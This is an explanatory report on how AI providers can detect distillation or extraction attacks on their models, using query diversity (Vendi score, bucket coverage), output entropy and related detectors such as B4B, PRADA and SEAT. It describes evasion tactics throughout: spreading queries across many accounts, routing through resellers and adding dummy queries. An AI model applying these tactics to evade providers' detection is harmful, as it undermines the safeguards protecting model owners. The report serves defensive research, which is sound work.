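# Detecting the distillation of AI models from query diversity, output entropy and reconstruction likelihood

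## What is a distillation attack, and what can the provider see of it?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends queries to a capable model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate its answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a customer who buys access to another company's model can also distill it without asking. AI companies call this a distillation attack or adversarial distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describe such campaigns against the two companies' models. Researchers had studied the problem for years under the name model extraction, which covers any copying of all or part of a model by querying it. Much of that older work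 dealt with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories.

Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Suppose a distiller has collected $N$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the teacher's answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest use of such data, the distiller adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce

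$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log P_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}),$$

where $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the $i$-th answer and $y_{i,<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student gives higher probability to the tokens that the teacher wrote. The distiller never needs the teacher's own parameters. For that reason, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the security measures that guard a model's parameters against theft do not stop it.

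### Permitted and unpermitted distillation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of abusing distillation but describes the technique itself as legitimate and useful. CNAS gives several examples of permitted use: Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers make custom-trained versions of its models.

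*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) argues that distilling a model without permission is not obviously illegal in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect a model's answers. Trade secret law fits badly because the provider gives its answers to anyone who pays, although one appeals court has accepted that using a bot to gather an otherwise infeasible amount of public data can be improper. Contract law is the most direct tool, since the major providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing systems on outputs. But those terms bind only the customers who accepted them, so a company that buys harvested answers from a broker may not breach any contract.

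Definitions of a distillation attack vary in breadth. OpenAI includes any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. CNAS counts only extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves the term for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. Detection depends heavily on scale and little on the distiller's nationality. A hobbyist who trains a model on a few hundred answers may break the same terms of service but leaves far less to measure. All these definitions depend on permission or purpose, which don't appear in the text of a query. Measuring traffic can therefore reveal at most that somebody is gathering training data, and the provider has to check its contracts to learn whether that customer was entitled to do so.

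### What a distiller collects

The simplest target is the teacher's final answer. Each answer gives the student an example to imitate, and the distiller can choose queries in areas where the student is weak. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) states that a few thousand queries and tens of dollars can be enough to replicate a model's capabilities, but it assumes this rather than measuring it. Distillers can also use the teacher to invent new tasks for the student to practise on, or to remove errors and duplicates from training data they already have.

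Token probabilities give a student model more information per query than text does. Suppose a teacher model continues the words "The patient probably has" with "influenza" at probability 0.6 and "pneumonia" at 0.3. A student that receives these probabilities learns from one query that both words were likely. Text shows only one continuation, so a student that receives only text would need many repeated answers to learn this. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, show formally that training on text raises the probability of the token the teacher chose, while training on probabilities reduces the distance between the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary. Commercial providers usually withhold the full distribution, so distillers work mostly from text, which slows distillation but does not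 prevent it. Using text alone, Liang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to within 0 to 3 percentage points of a commercial model with 175 billion on translation and question answering within a given domain.

Reasoning is the intermediate work that a model writes before it settles on an answer. It is valuable for distillation because the answer to a hard problem, on its own, doesn't show the student how to solve it. Jiang tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 10,000 training prompts. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems when trained on full answers, but only 31.4% when Jiang removed the worked steps and left the results. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a program already contains its own working. The teacher's separate thinking mode was off, so the experiment concerns steps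 written into the visible answer. Many providers withhold the model's internal reasoning or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls this internal reasoning "protected reasoning" and describes it as especially valuable training data, since it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

A distiller may also want the teacher to judge the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Almost anything can check a sum, as CNAS observes, but checking whether a student has correctly translated an entire codebase into another programming language takes a very capable model. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that a distiller can also collect reasoning by asking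 for the full explanation behind each grade. This traffic differs from ordinary question-and-answer collection because the student's attempts make up most of each query and the output may be as short as a single number.

A provider could reveal less in its model's outputs, but the outputs that make a model useful to customers also make it easier to imitate. *The Distillation Game* treats this problem as a contest between a teacher and an adaptive student. Detection appeals to providers partly because it doesn't change the answers honest customers get.

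### One skill or many

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of distillation. General-purpose distillation, which the paper calls task-agnostic, tries to reproduce the teacher's ability to follow instructions of every kind. The queries must therefore cover many fields, and the distiller typically needs many more of them. Task-specific distillation transfers one capability, such as mathematical reasoning or writing code, and uses all its queries on that capability.

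Diao and colleagues consider task-specific distillation the more relevant threat to commercial models. They cite the campaigns Anthropic disclosed, which targeted a few valuable skills such as coding and tool use. That evidence is one company's account of the campaigns it caught, and a detector tuned to narrow, repetitive traffic would catch narrow campaigns more often. The distinction matters when measuring query diversity, because a general-purpose distiller may send a broader mix of queries than almost any real customer, while a task-specific one may send a narrower mix. A rule that flags only unusual breadth would miss the task-specific distiller.

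### What reaches the provider

A company that runs the model on its own servers can see every query and every output, including any reasoning it withholds from the customer. It can record the probabilities the model assigned to each token. It also has the time of each request and the email address, payment method and network address of the account that sent it. CNAS sorts most of this into four kinds of signal: what the customer asks for, who the customer is, where the request comes from, and how the customer behaves over time.

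The provider cannot see what a customer does with the answers. A customer can read them, paste them into a report or train a model on them, and all three leave the same record on the provider's servers. Jiang includes this limit in the definition of the problem, where the provider can alter what it sends but cannot inspect its later use.

The record is less complete when a customer uses an intermediary. Requests to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one connection, can substitute their own credentials for the user's and spread one customer's requests among several hosts. Unauthorised resellers hide the buyer's identity and location, and they mix distillation queries with ordinary ones. But CNAS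 stresses that none of these intermediaries can hide the prompt from the company whose servers answer it. This explains the interest in measures based on queries and outputs, which a distiller can disguise but cannot keep out of the record.

An account is a poor unit for such measures. If a distiller controls $K$ accounts and sends $T$ queries from each, the student trains on $K \times T$ answers, as in the model that Diao and colleagues analyse. Two hundred accounts with 500 queries each yield 100,000 answers, while no account looks especially busy. Sessions and traffic windows are two other units that help. A session is the set of queries and answers that a provider groups as one user's activity over a stretch of time, though the grouping may be wrong when one user hides behind many accounts. A traffic window is a fixed number of queries that a detector evaluates together. *An Embarrassingly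 Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) allows the window to come from one account, a group of accounts or the provider's whole stream. A window that covers more accounts can capture a campaign spread across them, but legitimate queries can dilute the signal. If 75 queries in a window of 1,500 belong to a distiller, the other 95% are legitimate and pull any average towards normal.

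### Why a single query settles nothing

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly in distillation traffic. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A bank or a market research firm might send the same prompt, since an analyst who has to check the work would want the full reasoning as much as a distiller would. According to Anthropic, the purpose became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

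Individual attack queries often look harmless because, according to Liu and colleagues, published extraction attacks draw them from encyclopedia-like text, standard reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that every collection method it lists has benign uses.

Weak evidence can add up, however. If each query in a session is 1% more probable under distillation than under legitimate use, one query is almost no evidence, but a thousand independent queries are together $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as probable under distillation. Real sessions fall well short of this, because the provider does not know either probability and because queries from one user are not independent. A company that runs the same report template a thousand times has given the provider only one piece of evidence, so repetition alone is a doubtful sign of distillation.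 Detectors judge sessions or windows of queries rather than single queries because weak evidence can accumulate across them.

### Three measures and two error rates

Semantic diversity is how much a session's queries differ in meaning. A provider can compute it by turning each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Output entropy is how uncertain the model is about its output. The provider can compute it over the possible next tokens or over the meanings of repeated answers to one query. Reconstruction likelihood is the estimated probability that a student trained on the session's answers would reach a stated level of agreement with the teacher.

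The provider has to choose the values of these measures at which it will flag a session. Two rates describe how well that choice works. The counts in the table are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distillation sessions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of distillation sessions that the detector flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are distillation, and it depends on both rates and on how common distillation is.

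A looser threshold raises both rates and a stricter one lowers both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate that came with it. Liu and colleagues handle this by fixing a ceiling $\alpha$ on false alarms and then seeking the detector with the highest true positive rate among those that satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{legitimate window}) \le \alpha.$$

They put the ceiling first because large numbers of false alarms burden the analysts who must examine them.

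Filling in such a table requires knowing which sessions were distillation. Researchers know because they generate the attack queries themselves. A provider can count the sessions it flags, but it cannot see anyone train a student model, so it must usually rely on other evidence to infer which sessions were distillation. In one case, Anthropic compared the timing of suspicious traffic with the suspected company's public product roadmap.

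## Does the semantic diversity of a session's queries reveal distillation?

To measure how varied a session is, a provider first turns its queries into embeddings with a sentence encoder, a small language model that reads a text and outputs a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long. A session of $n$ queries becomes $n$ points. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the encoder bge-small-en-v1.5 and scale every vector to length 1. The similarity of two queries with vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ is then the dot product $z_i \cdot z_j$, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Identical queries have a similarity of 1, and unrelated queries ideally have a similarity of 0.

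### Three ways to measure spread

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise cosine distance,

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - z_i \cdot z_j\right),$$

which is 0 when all queries are identical and 1 when all are unrelated. It is cheap to compute. The similarities of all pairs add up to the squared length of the sum of the vectors, so the provider can keep a running total and never has to compare queries two by two.

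To measure coverage, the provider divides the embedding space into regions and computes the fraction that contain at least one query. Locality-sensitive hashing is a common way to make the regions. The provider draws, say, 12 random directions and records whether each query's vector points along or against each one. The 12 results form one of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible codes, and queries with the same code fall into the same region. Similar queries usually share a code.

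The third measure, the Vendi score, comes from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a habitat. Friedman and Dieng brought it to machine learning in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities, with $K_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right),$$

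where $0 \log 0$ counts as 0. Each eigenvalue is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions. As *VendiRL* (2025) explains, dividing $K$ by $n$ makes the eigenvalues sum to 1, so the formula can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy. (This entropy describes the queries and has nothing to do with the model's output entropy.) The score runs from 1, when all queries are identical, to $n$, when none resembles another.

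Four queries are enough to see how it behaves.

| The four queries | Mean distance | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| All identical | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Four paraphrases, every pair with similarity 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

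In the third row, $K/4$ consists of two blocks,

$$\frac{K}{4} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

and each block has one eigenvalue of 0.5 and one of 0. The entropy is $-2 \times 0.5 \log 0.5 = \log 2$, and its exponential is 2. The session contains four queries but effectively only two different ones.

The three measures can give different results. Suppose one session contains two unrelated questions, each sent 50 times, and another contains 100 different questions with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair. Both have a mean distance of about 0.5, but their Vendi scores are 2 and about 19. Coverage differs from the Vendi score mainly in how it treats rare queries. If a session has 97 copies of one question and three unrelated one-off questions, coverage will normally be four buckets, but the Vendi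 score is only about 1.2 because it weights each kind of query by its frequency. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) contrasts the Vendi score, which can handle duplicates, with determinantal point processes, a family of diversity measures that drop to zero if a set contains any duplicate. Such a measure would be useless on API traffic, where customers' programs routinely resend failed requests.

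Computing the Vendi score for a large session is slow. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy and benchmark of diversity measures, says the computation generally takes on the order of $n^2d + n^3$ operations for $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. With 100,000 queries, the second term alone is $10^{15}$. With cosine similarity, the score can be computed faster from a $d \times d$ matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the $n \times n$ similarity matrix. But cosine similarity also limits the score to at most $d$, so no session can score above 384 with an encoder that outputs 384 numbers.

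To interpret these numbers, the provider needs to know what legitimate traffic scores with the same encoder and window size. A session of ten queries cannot have a Vendi score above 10, so the provider has to compare windows of equal size. Many encoders also give unrelated texts a similarity well above 0, which lowers every score.

### Breadth as a sign of copying

The argument for measuring diversity is that a distiller with a limited budget should spread its queries out, because a student that trains on a thousand paraphrases of one question learns little more than it would from the first few. Diao and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument for answers. Their defence gives the accounts of one distiller overlapping answers, while the answers to any single account look normal. In the simplest case, $K$ accounts that send $T$ queries each all get the same $T$ answers. The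 bound on the gap between the student's training error and its true error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger. In their experiments, students of language models also did worse on mathematics and programming tests. However, the result concerns repeated answers, so it is weaker evidence about how varied the questions should be.

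Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, built a defence on query breadth. It protects image encoders, models that turn a picture into a vector which customers then use for their own tasks, such as recognising house numbers. They assume that a legitimate customer's queries serve one task and so occupy a small part of the embedding space, while a thief who wants to copy the whole encoder must send pictures of every kind. They cite earlier work in which thieves who queried with ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, got better copies than those who used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

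B4B tracks each user's coverage $C$ over 4,096 hash buckets. Ordinary tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. ImageNet queries filled about 80% after roughly 100,000. B4B does not flag anyone. It adds random noise to the vectors it returns, with standard deviation

$$\sigma(C) = \lambda\left(e^{\frac{C}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}} - 1\right).$$

With the chosen settings ($\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$), a user at 30% coverage gets noise of about 0.0002 and a user at 80% gets noise of 1. When the noise is about 0.5, classifiers that customers train on the vectors do no better than guessing. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. For thieves, the table gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the stolen encoder.

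| User | Queries | No defence | With B4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate customer | whole CIFAR-10 dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Thief using ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Thief using ImageNet | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Thief using LAION, a web image collection | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |

More ImageNet queries produced a slightly better copy without the defence but a far worse one with it, because the extra queries raised the thief's coverage and therefore the noise. A thief could keep each account's coverage low by splitting the queries among several accounts. B4B counters this by transforming each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers, so that answers from two accounts are inconsistent with each other. A copy made using two accounts, with 50,000 queries from each, had 39.6% accuracy. A text provider can't use this method, because shuffling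 the words in an answer would also make it useless to customers.

Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, the last two of whom also worked on B4B, applied the coverage idea to language models in 2026. Their defence, CAP, protects models that a company has adapted by prompt tuning, which trains a short prefix to the input and leaves the model unchanged. CAP distorts the output more as a user's coverage grows. According to Liu and colleagues, CAP cut attackers' accuracy from 86–94% to 51–53%, while legitimate users still got 79–88%.

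### When the distiller is the narrow user

B4B is designed to stop a thief who wants the entire encoder, and Dubiński and colleagues state that their adversary does not target a particular task. A thief who only wants to recognise house numbers would send pictures of house numbers, fill few buckets and receive almost clean vectors. For image encoders this may be acceptable, since customers use the vectors for small tasks anyway and the encoder's value lies in its generality.

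For language models the gap is much more serious, because a single skill such as programming is worth stealing. Fifty thousand different programming problems may be excellent training data, yet they cover a small part of the range of possible queries, which also includes recipes, legal questions and love letters. The session therefore looks narrow compared with the provider's overall traffic, while a general-purpose distiller's session looks broad. Liu and colleagues found that extraction queries could fall on either side of normal text traffic, and that detectors that flagged deviations in both directions caught far more of them.

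Raising alarms for both very high and very low diversity does not reliably identify distillation, because legitimate customers can have either. A chat application may send thousands of people's questions through one account, and these can be as diverse as a general-purpose distiller's queries. An accounting firm that extracts dates from invoices sends almost the same text all day, so its queries may well be less diverse than those of someone distilling programming skill. A high or low score is evidence of distillation only if the provider also knows what is normal for that kind of customer.

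The format of the queries can also lower the measured diversity. Many programs wrap a short question in a long fixed instruction. The encoder processes both, and the fixed part can dominate the vector, so a thousand different questions may look like copies of one query. This would affect the variations on a single prompt that Anthropic described. Removing the fixed part before computing the embeddings would give a higher and more informative score, but it would also discard one of the few pieces of evidence linking the accounts.

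The diversity score also depends on how the provider groups accounts. Suppose ten accounts send the same number of queries on ten unrelated subjects, and each account alone has a Vendi score of 4. Together they score 40, because the entropy of the combined set is the entropy of each part plus $\log 10$. A distiller who gives every account its own subject therefore looks narrow account by account and broad as a group, but so would ten unrelated honest customers.

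All three measures also discard the subject of the queries, so a session of chemistry questions and a session of tax questions can have the same spread. A provider can recover some of this information by comparing where the queries lie with where legitimate queries usually lie, as Liu and colleagues' detector does. That comparison measures how unusual a session is rather than how diverse it is.

### Distances between neighbouring queries

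Before commercial language models became widespread, researchers working on image classifiers used a more local measure, the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one. This suited the attacks of the time, in which an attacker typically began with a few real pictures, perhaps ten per category, and altered them in small steps to make thousands of synthetic ones. These steps moved the pictures towards the boundaries between categories, where the teacher's answers are most informative, and left a regular pattern of distances.

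*PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, looks for that pattern. It rests on a statistical regularity: distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The researchers expected the distances between an honest client's pictures to do the same, and the distances in an attack to pile up at particular values. The detector processes each client's queries in order:

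1. The teacher classifies the new picture, and PRADA computes the picture's Euclidean distance to the nearest stored picture in the same category.
2. PRADA adds this distance to the client's list. It stores the picture itself only if the distance exceeds a threshold, which keeps memory use low.
3. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA removes any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
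4. It runs a Shapiro–Wilk test on the rest and flags the client if the result $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$.

The test statistic is

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i} (x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar x$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ depend on how ordered samples from a normal distribution behave. $W$ is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others.

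Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They ran four attacks and recorded how many queries each had sent before PRADA flagged it.

| Attack | Digits, $\delta = 0.96$ | Signs, $\delta = 0.87$ | Signs, $\delta = 0.94$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps towards the nearest other category | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Large steps towards random categories | 130 | missed | 440 |
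| Random changes of colour | not run | 550 | 440 |
| Random images, then a search between them | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0.1%, with one test left out |

To measure the false positive rate, the researchers simulated honest clients, split each client's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50, and counted the blocks in which PRADA raised an alarm. The omitted test simulated a self-driving car that photographs the same road sign 30 times as it approaches. Those pictures are close together, while pictures of the next sign are far away, and at $\delta = 0.94$ this honest sequence set off many alarms. The researchers concluded that PRADA might not work reliably in every setting. In text, a customer who revises one document 30 times and then moves on to the next would produce a similar pattern.

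Even when PRADA detected an attack early, much could already have leaked. On digits, it flagged the random-category attack after 130 queries, but the attacker's first 100 real pictures were enough to train a student that agreed with the teacher 82.9% of the time. The full 102,400 queries raised agreement to 97.9%. On the harder traffic signs, agreement was 32.0% before the first synthetic query. An attacker could also hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve, but Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries.

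SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) replaced the distribution test with a count of near-duplicate pairs of queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had already proposed a related idea, that providers store past queries to catch adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by repeatedly altering an input slightly until the model makes a mistake. This search produces near-duplicate queries that a provider can detect, and the thieves' synthetic pictures came from a similar process.

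SEAT first trains a similarity encoder adversarially, using pictures altered to fool it, so that it learns to place an altered picture close to its original. SEAT then embeds an account's queries, counts the pairs that are closer than a set distance, and treats the account as an attacker's if there are too many. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the underlying idea, which is that extraction queries differ from benign ones in their similarity structure.

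The number of near-duplicate pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of queries, since $n$ queries form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose a provider closes an account at 50 near-duplicate pairs. If one pair in a hundred is a near-duplicate, the account reaches the limit after about 100 queries. At one pair in a million, it takes about 10,000 queries. A busy honest customer will therefore eventually reach any fixed limit, so the provider has to restart the count periodically or use the proportion of pairs that are near-duplicates instead.

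Zhang, Chen and Wagner measured SEAT's benefit by how many more accounts an attacker would need. Liu and colleagues report that SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and that attackers who adapted to it needed between 3.8 and 16 times as many accounts. These results are strong, but they depend on attacks that reuse altered versions of the same pictures.

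Some later attacks on classifiers leave no such trace. In KnockoffNets, the thief queries the teacher with ordinary pictures from another dataset, without altering any of them in small steps. *D-ADD* (2025), by Mei and colleagues, simulated this attack on classifiers for digits and small photographs and found that PRADA was insensitive to it, though it still worked against the older step-by-step attacks.

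Distilling a language model is more like KnockoffNets than like the attacks PRADA and SEAT were meant to catch. A distiller can take real questions from textbooks, forums and public datasets, and doesn't need to move a sentence in tiny steps towards a boundary between categories. When Liu and colleagues tried both detectors on text, both were less reliable than they had been originally. Counting near-duplicates could still catch a distiller that sends one template tens of thousands of times, but it would also catch the accounting firm with its invoices.

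## What does output entropy add?

Semantic diversity depends only on the queries, so a provider could compute it without running the model. Output entropy also depends on how the model responds. Two sessions of mathematics problems may have the same Vendi score even though the model's outputs are almost certain in one and very uncertain in the other. Entropy would help a provider detect distillers if they tend to send one of these kinds of problem.

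Shannon's formula for entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

takes a list of options with probabilities $p_i$ and gives their uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits. Two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.32$, or about 0.47 bits, and four equally likely options have 2 bits. The options can be tokens, meanings or kinds of query, so three different quantities share the name.

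### Tokens, meanings and queries

Next-token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens it could write next. At position $j$ of an answer $y$ to a query $x$, it is

$$H_j = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, y_{<j}) \log_2 P(v \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The provider can average $H_j$ over every output token in a session. This is cheap, since the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. Outsiders can approximate it if the provider returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) used such partial lists to look for false statements in the answers of commercial models. Its median AUROC was 0.67. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5, and 0.67 is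 a modest result.

Next-token entropy also counts differences of wording that don't matter. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. But the first two mean the same thing, and merging them leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have only 0.47 bits. Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure semantic entropy and compute it in three steps:

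1. The model generates several answers to the same query.
2. A much smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The probabilities in each group are summed, and the entropy formula is applied to the groups.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a version that needs only the text of the answers. It estimates the probability of each meaning as the share of answers grouped under it. If ten answers fall into groups of 8, 1 and 1, the semantic entropy is about 0.92 bits. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over token sequences. However, the method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered a question about a launch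 date sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and treated the model as uncertain.

The main drawback for a provider is the extra computation. Generating ten answers to every query would take roughly ten times as much computation, so semantic entropy is practical only for a sample of queries or for accounts already under suspicion. If a distiller sends the same query many times, the provider can use the answers already on record instead of generating more. Semantic entropy also falls to zero when all the answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore combines it with token probabilities, which can still indicate some uncertainty in such cases.

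The third quantity is the entropy of the queries. A session divided equally between two topics has 1 bit of topic entropy, whatever the model answers. Like the Vendi score, this measures query diversity. A provider can also apply the next-token formula to the words of a prompt, which uses the model's probabilities but measures the prompt rather than the output. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this method to detect prompts that an attacker has optimised to make a model misbehave. Its detector raises an alarm when the entropy along the user's message departs for long enough from a baseline computed on the provider's own fixed instructions.

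### Why a distiller might seek uncertain outputs

The main argument comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, argue that a thief who pays for each query faces almost the same problem. Their simplest example is a classifier that assigns $-1$ to every number below an unknown threshold and $+1$ to every number above it. Finding the threshold to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random examples, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries if the learner always asks about the middle of the remaining interval. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 10 queries instead of 1,000.

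The student is least certain of the label in the middle of the interval. For more complex classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random points, queried the one closest to the student's current boundary between categories, retrained the student and repeated. For kernel support vector machines, this was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier extraction method. If distillers of language models chose queries in the same way, their sessions might contain an unusually large share of borderline cases, on which the teacher would be uncertain too.

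Active learning chooses queries using the student's uncertainty, but the provider can measure only the teacher's. The two agree near the end of a successful extraction, when the student has become a close copy of the teacher, but they can be very different early on. A student that cannot do calculus is uncertain about every integral and has the most to learn from those queries, while the teacher may solve them all with near certainty.

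The training loss makes the difference precise. Let $P$ be the teacher's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the student's. If the teacher samples its tokens from $P$, the student's expected loss at that position is

$$-\sum_v P(v)\log_2 Q(v) = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the second term. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.25, with one alternative token making up the rest in each case, the teacher's entropy is 0.08 bits but the student has 1.9 bits to gain. If both models give two tokens equal probability, the teacher's entropy is a full bit and the student has nothing to gain.

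Another argument is that high-entropy outputs reveal more of the teacher's distribution, since a teacher that assigns 99.9% probability to one word reveals little beyond that word. This argument is strongest when the distiller receives the full token probabilities, which commercial providers usually withhold.

Active learning may also not help extraction much in practice. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that some extraction papers report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, while the active-learning literature reports weaker results in similar settings. It attributes much of the apparent success to data the attackers already had. If choosing uncertain queries helps only slightly, the provider has little reason to expect distillers to do it and so produce high output entropy.

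### Measurements on image classifiers

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, measured the teacher's output entropy during several attacks on image classifiers. Their defence makes users solve a computational puzzle before they receive an answer, rather than flagging anyone. The puzzle becomes harder as the user's queries appear to extract more information. The main version estimates how much they extract by measuring disagreement among many models trained on separate parts of the data, but the researchers also tried entropy, which added no noticeable time to answering a query.

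They simulated an ordinary user by sending random pictures of the kind the teacher was trained on. The table shows their entropy totals divided by the number of queries, with the accuracy of a student trained on the answers in brackets.

| Source of the queries | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary user | 3.8 (98.4%) | 39 (94.7%) | 20 (89.6%) |
| KnockoffNets, with pictures from another dataset | 437 (98.7%) | 437 (92.5%) | 189 (87.8%) |
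| A few real pictures, altered in small steps | 4.6 (82.4%) | 57 (44.6%) | 78 (28.2%) |
| MixMatch, with pictures of the right kind | 3.6 (99.5%) | 39 (97.2%) | 22 (91.7%) |

*Teacher's output entropy per 1,000 queries*

KnockoffNets, the attack that PRADA missed in Mei and colleagues' tests, produced about 10 to 116 times as much entropy per query as the ordinary user. MixMatch produced almost the same entropy as the ordinary user, yet it gave the most accurate copies on all three tasks. In MixMatch, the thief labels 8,000 random pictures of the right kind with the teacher's answers and trains on them plus 8,000 unlabelled ones. High entropy was therefore a sign that the pictures were unfamiliar to the teacher. Thieves who lack suitable data often send such pictures, but sending them is not the same as copying.

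This distinction matters for language models because their training data cover a very wide range of text. A distiller who takes questions from textbooks and public forums is in the same position as the MixMatch thief, since the teacher has probably trained on similar material.
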